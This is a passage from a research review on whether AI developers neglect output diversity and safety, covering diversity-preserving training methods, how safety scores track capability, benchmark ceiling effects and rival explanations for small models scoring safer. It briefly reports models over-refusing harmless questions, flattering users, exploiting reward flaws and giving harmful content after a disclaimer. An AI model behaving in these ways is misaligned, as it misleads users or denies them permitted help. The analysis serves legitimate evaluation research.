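The simplest change would be to adjust β, but raising and lowering it both have drawbacks. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty delayed collapse in mathematics training, but accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the training prompts. *Shaping Anchors for Guided Exploration in RLVR of LLMs* (2026) reports that weakening the penalty can increase variety but often makes training unstable, lowers accuracy on the first try, or leads models to exploit flaws in the reward.

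Changing the rewards looks more promising. GX-Chen and colleagues give extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. In the example of two equally good riddles with odds of nine to one, an extra reward of 0.044 for the rarer one would make the odds even. They report more variety with no loss of quality in both language models and models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability of that answer. Without a penalty, the model should then give answers in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would produce odds of about 1.1 to 1. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) also reports greater variety without lower quality, and often with higher quality.

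Olmo lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and some methods target that stage. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* introduces one called TOFU, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and keeps the model from becoming too certain. The results below are for short stories. The first number measures how much phrasing a model's stories share, so lower means more varied, and the second rates their quality out of 5.

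| | Base model | Standard fine-tuning | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4, 3.9 | 22.5, 4.8 | 12.7, 4.6 |
| Olmo 2 13B | 12.3, 3.7 | 24.5, 4.8 | 11.9, 4.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3, 2.9 | 23.8, 3.7 | 10.8, 3.6 |

TOFU kept most of the gain in quality and nearly all of the base models' variety. It also produced more distinct answers than standard fine-tuning on NoveltyBench. Accuracy on knowledge tests stayed about the same. For two models that already had safety training, TOFU didn't raise the share of malicious requests they answered. The other models answered most such requests anyway, so testing them couldn't show much about TOFU's effect on safety.

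The drawback was clearer in mathematics. With TOFU, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.0% of school problems in at least one of several attempts, up from 81.7%, but its average success per attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. The paper describes such declines as slight, and in the other eight comparisons they were under four points or absent. The change would benefit a researcher who can check many attempts, but a student who asks once would be more likely to get a wrong answer. In story writing, a rival method produced even more variety than TOFU, but Mistral's quality score fell to 2.5, well below the base model's.

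A developer could also train on answers from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues advise against relying on one or two teacher models if variety matters, although they didn't test this advice directly. They expect broader data to slow the loss of variety, but think a lasting improvement may also require a different training method.

### Is anyone neglecting the remedies?

The remedies suggest that developers could keep more variety with little loss of quality, at least in stories and other open-ended writing. This is the best support so far for the claim that developers neglect output diversity. It applies less well to mathematics, where some methods make single answers less reliable.

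But most of these remedies date from 2026, so developers can hardly have neglected them when training the models of 2024. The main tests of TOFU and of human survey data used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and TOFU is the only training remedy here with a reported test on harmful requests. A company would want to know whether the benefits carry over to a flagship model and whether that model would still refuse harmful requests.

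Academic researchers also left obvious options untried, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a "surprising oversight" that the field concentrated on the standard penalty and hardly examined the alternatives. (GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself.)

None of this evidence shows which remedies the large companies have tried. Surprisal rose from DeepSeek V3-0324 to V3.2, which shows that a developer's training choices can make a large difference, but not that DeepSeek was aiming for variety. Surprisal fell back to 1.81 bits in V4-pro, as one might expect if DeepSeek wasn't monitoring variety.

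## How far do safety and diversity scores measure capability instead?

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable, even if it is no safer. A large model may do well on an ethics quiz mainly because it reads well. A tiny model may fail to explain how to make a toxic gas because it can't give a coherent explanation of anything. This problem, the capability–safety confound, can make either model look safer than it is, and diversity scores have a similar weakness.

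### One capability score and many safety tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely common safety tests follow capability. They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. For each benchmark, they converted a model's score to *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average model. They then looked for the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

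capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This score, called the first principal component, captured 71% of the variation across the benchmarks, so one number summarises a chat model's capability fairly well. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 4.58, and Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on capability and on each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. The correlation between two rankings is

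ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety test near that level tells a buyer little that a capability test wouldn't. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low.

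| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that raters prefer | +0.79 |
| AdvGLUE | Answers correctly despite typos and distractions | +0.66 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreak text | −0.28 |
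| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks that another model refines | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests in the study correlated strongly with capability. These scores also rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA), so a developer could improve them by building a bigger model without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety result. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and BBQ's creators had included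 it only for comparison.

A test designed to trip models up can correlate with capability as strongly as an ordinary one. AdvGLUE adds typos and irrelevant sentences to questions from GLUE, an older language test. Scores on the original questions correlated with capability at 0.62, and scores on the altered ones at 0.66.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, and lower is better. It splits into two parts:

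Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

where "accuracy" means the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time but always completely certain scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the overconfident model wins because it knows more. Across language models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

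### Does progress lift everything?

Ren and colleagues describe a common assumption that capability gains improve safety along with everything else. The upper half of the table partly supports this. More capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits their users whether or not anyone set out to improve truthfulness. Because scores can rise without deliberate effort, a higher TruthfulQA score can be evidence that truthfulness isn't lagging, but it is poor evidence that developers worked on it.

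Critics could cite the lower half of the table, which contradicts the assumption, but its results vary in strength. WMDP measures what a model knows, so a model that learns more biology does worse even if it would refuse to share any of it. The sycophancy result is better evidence for critics because it concerns behaviour. The jailbreak results are weak. With 26 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.39 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and only TAP's is. A few models may also strongly affect the correlations. Llama 2, for example, is not very capable by these measures but refuses unusually often.

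A correlation between safety and capability scores across developers doesn't prove that the safety tests measure capability. A rich developer may build more capable models and also pay for more safety training, in which case safety scores would rise with capability even on a test that measured safety perfectly.

Newer models give little evidence that safety generally improves or declines as capability rises. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure in the original 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added in July 2026 and −0.16 across all 40. These estimates are uncertain enough that the original relationship might still hold. Within individual companies, the correlation with capability averaged −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks.

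*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous capabilities, likewise found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general ability. Judging by these tests of behaviour, we can't assume that capability gains will make a model either safer or more dangerous.

Removing the effect of capability doesn't leave a single measure of safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare tests whose scores don't simply follow capability. The three jailbreak tests agreed closely with one another, but many of the others barely agreed with any other test, so a model that resists jailbreaks may still flatter its users.

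### Tests that nearly every model passes

A test can also fail because it is too easy. HELM Safety is the clearest example, since most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. It averages results on social bias, obviously dangerous requests, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helping and refusing. Stanford HAI suggests that leading models are approaching a ceiling where the tests no longer distinguish between them.

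Item response theory, which examiners use to compare exam questions, shows why. It estimates the chance that a model passes a question as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is how safe the model is, *b* is how hard the question is, and *a* is how sharply the question separates models. Suppose two models have θ of 1 and 2, and *a* is 1. On an easy question with *b* = −3, they pass 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. On a hard one with *b* = 1.5, they pass 38% and 62% of the time. The same difference in safety produces a gap of one point on the easy question and 24 points on the hard one.

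Harder tests do spread out models' scores. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which updates its prompts to keep them difficult, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By contrast, 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores in *Safety, or Just Capability?* refused every request, so the test couldn't rank those 11 against each other.

Safety scores near the maximum can hide differences between models. If a flagship and a smaller model from the same family both score 0.97, they may be equally safe, or either may be much safer against a determined attacker. Small gaps near the maximum can also matter. If the scores were simple pass rates, a model at 0.98 would fail half as often as one at 0.96. But on a component with only 100 prompts, such as SimpleSafetyTests, that difference is two answers.

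An average can also hide a trade-off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation in results, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on tests such as HarmBench tended to do worse on a test of over-refusal. Strictness was almost unrelated to a second ability, which covered TruthfulQA and a set of questions that models shouldn't answer. Two models with the same average could therefore behave differently, one refusing too much and the other helping too readily.

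### Models too weak to judge

The confound works the other way for very small models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study from August 2026, tested 26 models with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters. Automated judges scored 715,312 answers from four test suites, giving 1 for safe, 0 for harmful and 0.5 for unclear. An unclear answer is neither harmful help nor a plain refusal, and is often nonsense or off topic.

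Averaged across the 26 models, 55% of answers were unclear on HarmBench, 35% on AirBench and 29% on SALAD-Bench. On SimpleSafetyTests, which uses short, blunt requests, about 6% were unclear. The SALAD-Bench figure partly depends on cut-offs the researchers chose, because its judge has no "unclear" label.

How researchers count these answers can decide which model looks safer. Suppose a small model gives 10 harmful, 30 safe and 60 unclear answers to 100 requests, and a large model gives 25 harmful, 60 safe and 15 unclear.

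| Treatment of unclear answers | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Give half credit | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Leave out | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Count as safe | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With half credit for unclear answers, the small model scores (30 + 60 × 0.5)/100 = 0.60 and the large one (60 + 15 × 0.5)/100 = 0.675. Leaving out the unclear answers gives 30/40 = 0.75 for the small model and 60/85 = 0.71 for the large one. The large model leads whenever an unclear answer earns less than two-thirds of a point. An attack success rate counts only harmful answers, which in effect gives every unclear answer full credit, so the small model does better, with a rate of 10% compared with 25% for the large one.

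The same thing happens with real models. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that was trained only to continue text, scored better on AirBench than Llama 3.2 3B, a modern chat model with safety training.

| AirBench | Harmful | Unclear | Safe | Score with half credit | Score without unclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 XL | 25% | 58% | 17% | 0.46 | 0.40 |
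| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 7% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 model and gave harmful answers more than three times as often. This is probably because it could write coherently enough to be harmful, though the scores alone might suggest that OpenAI had neglected its safety. Nobody trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so even the "safe" answers were probably not refusals in any useful sense.

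Several findings suggest that the "unclear" label tracks writing quality. Answers were more often labelled unclear when they were less fluent and less related to the prompt. A program trained on answers from 20 of the models could predict which answers from the other six would get the label, with a balanced accuracy of about 80% on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench, where guessing would give 50%. A model's parameter count correlated only weakly with its share of unclear answers (−0.27, not statistically significant). Training to follow instructions was more clearly associated with fewer unclear answers (−0.49).

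The choice of judge mattered too. GPT-4o and a large Llama model gave the same label to 75% of HarmBench answers from 16 models and directly contradicted each other on only 4%. Most of their disagreements were over whether an answer was unclear. This was enough to make the rankings unstable, because they depended on how the researchers treated unclear answers. Across the different treatments, a typical model's rank varied by about 7 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with Llama. On SimpleSafetyTests, it varied by only about one place with either judge.

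Low capability can also make a model look worse than it is. One 1.5-billion-parameter model often replied "Okay" to multiple-choice questions about social bias instead of picking A, B or C. It scored close to zero, but we can't tell from that score whether it was biased.

The best way to treat unclear answers depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a model for a phone may care only that 10 answers in 100 are harmful rather than 25, whatever the reason. A critic who wants to show that the developer neglected the large model needs to know what each model does with requests it understands. Leaving out unclear answers comes closer to measuring that, but it removes different prompts for each model, probably the harder ones for the small model. It would be fairer to compare the two only on prompts where both gave a clear answer.

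This confound is only a limited defence of large models. On AirBench, unclear answers were much rarer among models with at least 7 billion parameters, so the confound matters most when one of the models being compared is tiny or has had little post-training.

### Nonsense that counts as variety

An incoherent model can also appear varied, because nonsense rarely repeats. NoveltyBench's utility score guards against this, but studies that measure only the similarity of embeddings do not. One of those studies is the source of the best-known claim that language models all sound alike.

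Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models. They reported results for 25 of the models, each of which answered 100 requests 50 times. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The researchers reported that the 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. They concluded that developers would need to address the problem in training.

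Their baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, only about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, from September 2026, argues that this is far too low. A blurb for an invented religion has almost nothing in common with an answer about oxygen in the air, but two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a tone, even if their ideas are completely different. Staying on topic is part of being a capable model, and it raises the similarity score even if no ideas repeat.

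The re-examination therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still roughly two to three times as high, so the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original baseline made it seem.

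The evidence doesn't support the claim about two clusters, though correcting it hardly makes the models look more imaginative. A language model labelled the metaphors for time in 750 new answers and in 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones, while weavers appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%. There was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and many of the rare ones came from models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing sameness, because it produced the least variety within each model out of 12 topics.

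In another of the original measurements, Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. That number would be 1 if each model had its own distinct style and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. This result is harder to interpret because nobody has established what the number would be for 25 varied writers answering the same question.

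The conclusion about training is weaker still, because it was based on the failure of one sampling method. In the re-examination, more imaginative prompts spread the embeddings out. Among answers with an identifiable idea, they also reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't change significantly, and the researchers didn't measure quality. So prompting can reduce sameness somewhat, but this experiment doesn't show that it is enough.

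Neither study compared the models with people. The re-examination team tried a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers they collected. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares about three human answers to each of 390 prompts in 13 languages with 50 answers from each of 23 open models. The human answers came from an existing set written by volunteers.

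| | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |

The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, where the gap in similarity is 0.093. The gap is larger when one model is asked repeatedly, but there is no equivalent human comparison because nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. The models' answers were also about four times as long as people's, which could affect similarity. When Davey and colleagues cut answers to 500 characters and used two other measures, including one based only on shared strings of letters, the gap between a single model and people barely changed.

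When Davey and colleagues read the models' answers, they found that two of the smallest models, Gemma 3 with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, looked highly varied in languages such as Japanese and Basque because they had produced incoherent strings of characters. Only eight of the 253 possible pairs of models were less alike than people were, and each included either the smallest Gemma or a Qwen model with 600 million parameters.

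Davey and colleagues found that models that translated better into a language also gave more uniform answers in it. The relationship held after the researchers dropped the combinations of model and language in which more than a fifth of the answers were in the wrong language. That filter wouldn't catch nonsense in the right language, so some failures may remain. Still, the result suggests that part of the trade-off between competence and variety is real rather than a product of failed answers. The NoveltyBench results for Gemma 2 suggest the same in English.

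### Reporting rules that would help

Publishing the shares of harmful, safe and unclear answers separately would remove much of the confusion with little extra work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* also proposes multiplying the average score by the share of clear answers. In the worked example, this gives the small model 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and the large one 0.675 × 0.85 = 0.57. The adjustment is useful for showing that the small model's score rests on little evidence, but 0.24 should not be read as a sign of danger. It is safer to report the ranking under several treatments of unclear answers and call the result a tie if the order changes.

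Safety scores should also come with an over-refusal rate and, ideally, labels from more than one judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automated judges on questions from several benchmarks. It also describes a shift from treating all refusals as equally good to giving credit for helpful ones that explain why the model can't do what the user asked.

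Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report each new safety test's correlation with capability and check it again as training methods change. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models on risk separately from their text and image abilities. The risk score is an average of six tests of dangerous behaviour, so readers also need the individual results.

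For diversity, researchers should report how many answers are coherent and on topic, and compare those answers with human answers to the same prompts. A quality score can help, but it may penalise originality. Jiang and colleagues found that automated judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers were similar in overall quality.

Researchers may not keep controlling for capability, however. Ren and colleagues point out that early research on corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for it, and that later work moved away from them. They prefer measures with the control built in, such as calibration error, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy.

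## What else differs between small and large models besides neglect?

If the scoring is sound and a small model refuses more harmful requests than a larger one from the same developer, the developer may have put too little work into making the larger model safe. In that case, a modest amount of extra work should close the gap without making anything else much worse. But the two models usually differ in other ways too, and several of those differences could produce the same gap.

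| Rival explanation | What it predicts | A test that separates it from neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Different post-training or safety data | Models of the same size differ widely, depending on their training | Train both sizes on one recipe |
| Training on a larger model's outputs | The small model copies its teacher's habits or loses its own | Train it with and without the teacher's answers |
| Release date | The newer model does better, whatever its size | Compare models from the same date, over several generations |
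| Filters in the serving system | The gap disappears without the filters | Run both models bare, or both behind the same filter |
| Selective reporting | Small models win in some families and lose in others | Choose the comparisons in advance and publish them all |
| A real trade-off | Every gain in safety costs something else, even with the best method | Add safety training and measure the other attributes |
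| A problem nobody can yet solve | Scores stay low even where researchers have nothing to sell | Add effort and see whether scores move |

Some of these differences overlap with neglect. For instance, a large model may be less safe because its training included fewer safety examples, and that may have happened because nobody at the company checked.

### How pooling developers can reverse a result

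Suppose a careful developer makes only small models, with 0.3 and 3 billion parameters, and they score 90 and 92 on a safety test. A careless developer makes only large ones, with 30 and 300 billion parameters, and they score 70 and 72. A straight line fitted to all four scores falls by 7.6 points with each tenfold increase in size, but among each developer's own models, a tenfold increase adds two points.

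Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Subtracting each family's average, 91 or 71, from its scores corrects for it, leaving −1 and +1 in both families and a slope of +2. If the careful developer built a model with 300 billion parameters and its trend continued, the model would score 96. Critics who relied on the pooled data would be right that a developer was neglecting safety but wrong to attribute the neglect to model size.

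Pooling can't explain a gap within one family. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers from Gemma 3 models rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 4 billion and 15.6% at 12 billion, before falling to 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often wrote an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. But Gautam and colleagues tested the same four sizes in Norwegian and found the larger ones safer. Whether Gemma 3 gets safer with size therefore depends on the test, perhaps because Gautam and colleagues' scores also counted mistakes.

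### Recipes, teachers and release dates

Post-training can change a model's safety score a lot even when its size stays the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, taken from different points in its training. Another model classified each final answer as safe or unsafe.

| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
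|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The RL-Zero versions, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, ranged from 10.3% to 55.7% on SORRY-Bench depending on which tasks the training rewarded. Preference training raised the unsafe rate of both Instruct and Think, much as Wang and colleagues found in other small models. A developer that used a different mix of these stages for its flagship than for a smaller model could easily create a gap of several points between them.

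Distillation can raise or lower a small model's scores. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that learning harmless tasks from a teacher made student models more useful but more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model leaked private information less often than ordinary chat models, but refused 32% of harmless questions in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.5% for the chat models.

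Large and small students of the same teacher model can also differ in safety. Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 51% of plain questions, compared with 27% for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. They suspect that the teacher's examples included too little about safety. The larger student may have learned the teacher's unsafe behavior better.

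Comparisons of small and large models can also confound size with release date. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted requests in verse better than the larger Opus 4.1, but it was also the newer model. In Zolfaghari's study, the larger Llama was newer (3.3 rather than 3.1).

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more flattery and agreement. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model did worse than Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, both improved, and Pro did slightly better than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). Size alone can't explain a gap that reverses from one generation to the next. Google may have corrected something it had neglected or changed its training for other reasons, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

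### Filters and lucky results

Stanford HAI reports that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 earned a "very good" grade on AILuminate without external filters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the same grade with them. Stanford HAI warns that results with and without filters aren't directly comparable, so the shared grade doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

When Wang and colleagues put a 1-billion-parameter safety classifier in front of their small models, it cut the success rate of most attacks by about half. With that reduction, a model on which 30% of attacks succeed would score 15% and appear safer than an unfiltered model on which 20% succeed. The filter did little against the most elaborate attacks, so how much it distorts a comparison also depends on which attacks are tested.

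Chance can produce a striking family as well. If size has no effect and a family has three models, their safety scores can fall in any of six orders with equal probability. The smallest model will come out safest and the largest least safe in one family out of six. Among ten such families, the probability of finding at least one with that pattern is

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Someone could report that family honestly and still mislead readers. With five sizes, a perfect inverse order would occur by chance in one of every 120 families, on average. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that most of the closest earlier studies used two to five sizes or mixed model families, and that they defined safety differently. It preregisters its own measurements, stating the planned comparisons before the results are seen.

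The two sides could also support their cases with different measures from the same study. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. As the model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, "language shortcuts" fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while "visual sycophancy" rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The two shares add up to about 100% at both sizes, so they are probably parts of one total, in which case one had to rise as the other fell.

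Selective reporting is a weaker explanation when researchers account for all their tests. Wang and colleagues calculated 65 correlations between attack success and features such as size. About three would pass the usual threshold by chance even if none of the features mattered, so the researchers applied a stricter one. The correlations for the two attacks that worked better on larger models still passed.

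### What safety training costs in other abilities

A developer may know how to make its flagship model safer but choose not to because that would make the model worse at something else. Stanford HAI's review of such trade-offs describes a test of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 scored highest on robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67), but Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic answers (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic answers.

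Different models led on different attributes, but that doesn't prove a trade-off, because the models came from several developers who may have had different priorities. Deliberately changing one model gives better evidence. The review also covers a study by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained image classifiers to improve fairness, privacy, explainability or robustness one at a time. Adding noise to protect privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points, and no method improved all four attributes. Training on more varied images had the fewest side effects.

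Developers can sometimes avoid a trade-off between two attributes by paying for more computing power, so a company that says it can't have both may be unwilling to pay for both. In a third study, by Wasif and colleagues (2025), several institutions trained a shared model without pooling their data. Protecting privacy with noise lowered accuracy on Alzheimer's scans by 14.8 points. Encryption kept the results fairer but needed two to three times as much computing power.

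For language models, the clearest measurements concern reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance caused by safety training:

safety tax = reasoning score before − reasoning score after

or zero if the score doesn't fall. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to reason. They gave it 1,000 examples of either short, immediate refusals or refusals with a long chain of reasoning. Accuracy is the average of three tests in mathematics and science.

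| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model plus short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model plus reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points when it used short refusals and by 7.1 points when it used reasoned ones. Short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason.

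However, the table also shows that reasoning training more than tripled the share of harmful answers. Latif and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen3, which lets users turn step-by-step reasoning on or off without changing the model.

| Unsafe final answers | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 47.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 18.3% |
| Reasoning on | 52.8% | 40.8% | 18.9% | 20.0% |

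A flagship that spends longer reasoning could therefore be less safe than a small model that answers at once, even if both had the same safety training. (The two larger Qwen models ran in compressed form, so the table is a better guide to the effect of reasoning than to the effect of size.)

Huang and colleagues' results vary too much to support their claim that the trade-off seems unavoidable. After training on reasoned refusals, a second model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1, lost only one point on a science test. A third model lost eight points and became no safer. The refusals came from a model related to DeepSeek-R1, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on familiar material does less damage.

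Later work supports that idea. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote safety examples to match the way the model already wrote. With the same short refusals that did so much damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and safety held up. *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports a large gain in safety from eight examples, with a drop of about 1% on a science test. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had a model write its own safety examples, which preserved its reasoning. The model gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time, against 11.5% with SAFEPATH trained on the same prompts.

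These easy gains may be narrow. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained models, one trained with the SAFEPATH method. Both responded safely every time a harmful request appeared openly in a long text, but less reliably when they had to piece the request together from fragments. According to the study, stronger safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

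Much of the loss comes from crude methods, so a developer whose model still loses 30 points could reduce that with a better one. The loss that remains with the best method is the real trade-off, and nobody has published a measurement of it for a flagship model.

### A problem that academics haven't solved either

Attacks on large models may succeed because nobody knows how to stop them. Progress against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, has been slow even among researchers with no product to sell. In the most popular test, a model sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as horses and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, usually too little for a person to notice.

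Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Of the 98 models that Bunzel (2026) reviewed for this test in *VanillaBench*, the most robust reached 75.3%. Ordinary models classify up to 99.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

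Many researchers have worked on the problem. Researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's automated continuation of the list had another 2,806 by September 2026. Both lists cover every kind of adversarial example, so only some of the papers are about photographs.

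More computing power makes image models better at classifying deliberately altered pictures, but progress is slow. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and projected that accuracy on these pictures would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors. People also score only about 90%, because some pictures no longer look like their labels after being altered, so part of the remaining gap is due to a fault in the test.

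Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models scored between 3.5 and 17.5 points lower, depending on the test. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models are harder to defend than image models. Researchers can state exactly how an attacker may change a photograph and what counts as a wrong answer, but a jailbreak can be any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Programs once found the strongest attacks on image models, but people still find better attacks on language models than programs do, so developers can't easily generate the worst cases to train against. They also blame careless evaluation for some of academics' slow progress.

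This record is good evidence that outcomes can lag without commercial pressure. It explains less well why small models beat large ones, since an unsolved problem should affect both. Bartoldson and colleagues note that larger image models, trained on more data, have been more robust. Difficulty could favour a small language model if attacks depend on abilities the model lacks, as some disguised requests seem to. Difficulty has little bearing on repetitive riddles, because no attacker is looking for new ways to make a model repeat itself.

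### Experiments that hold more fixed

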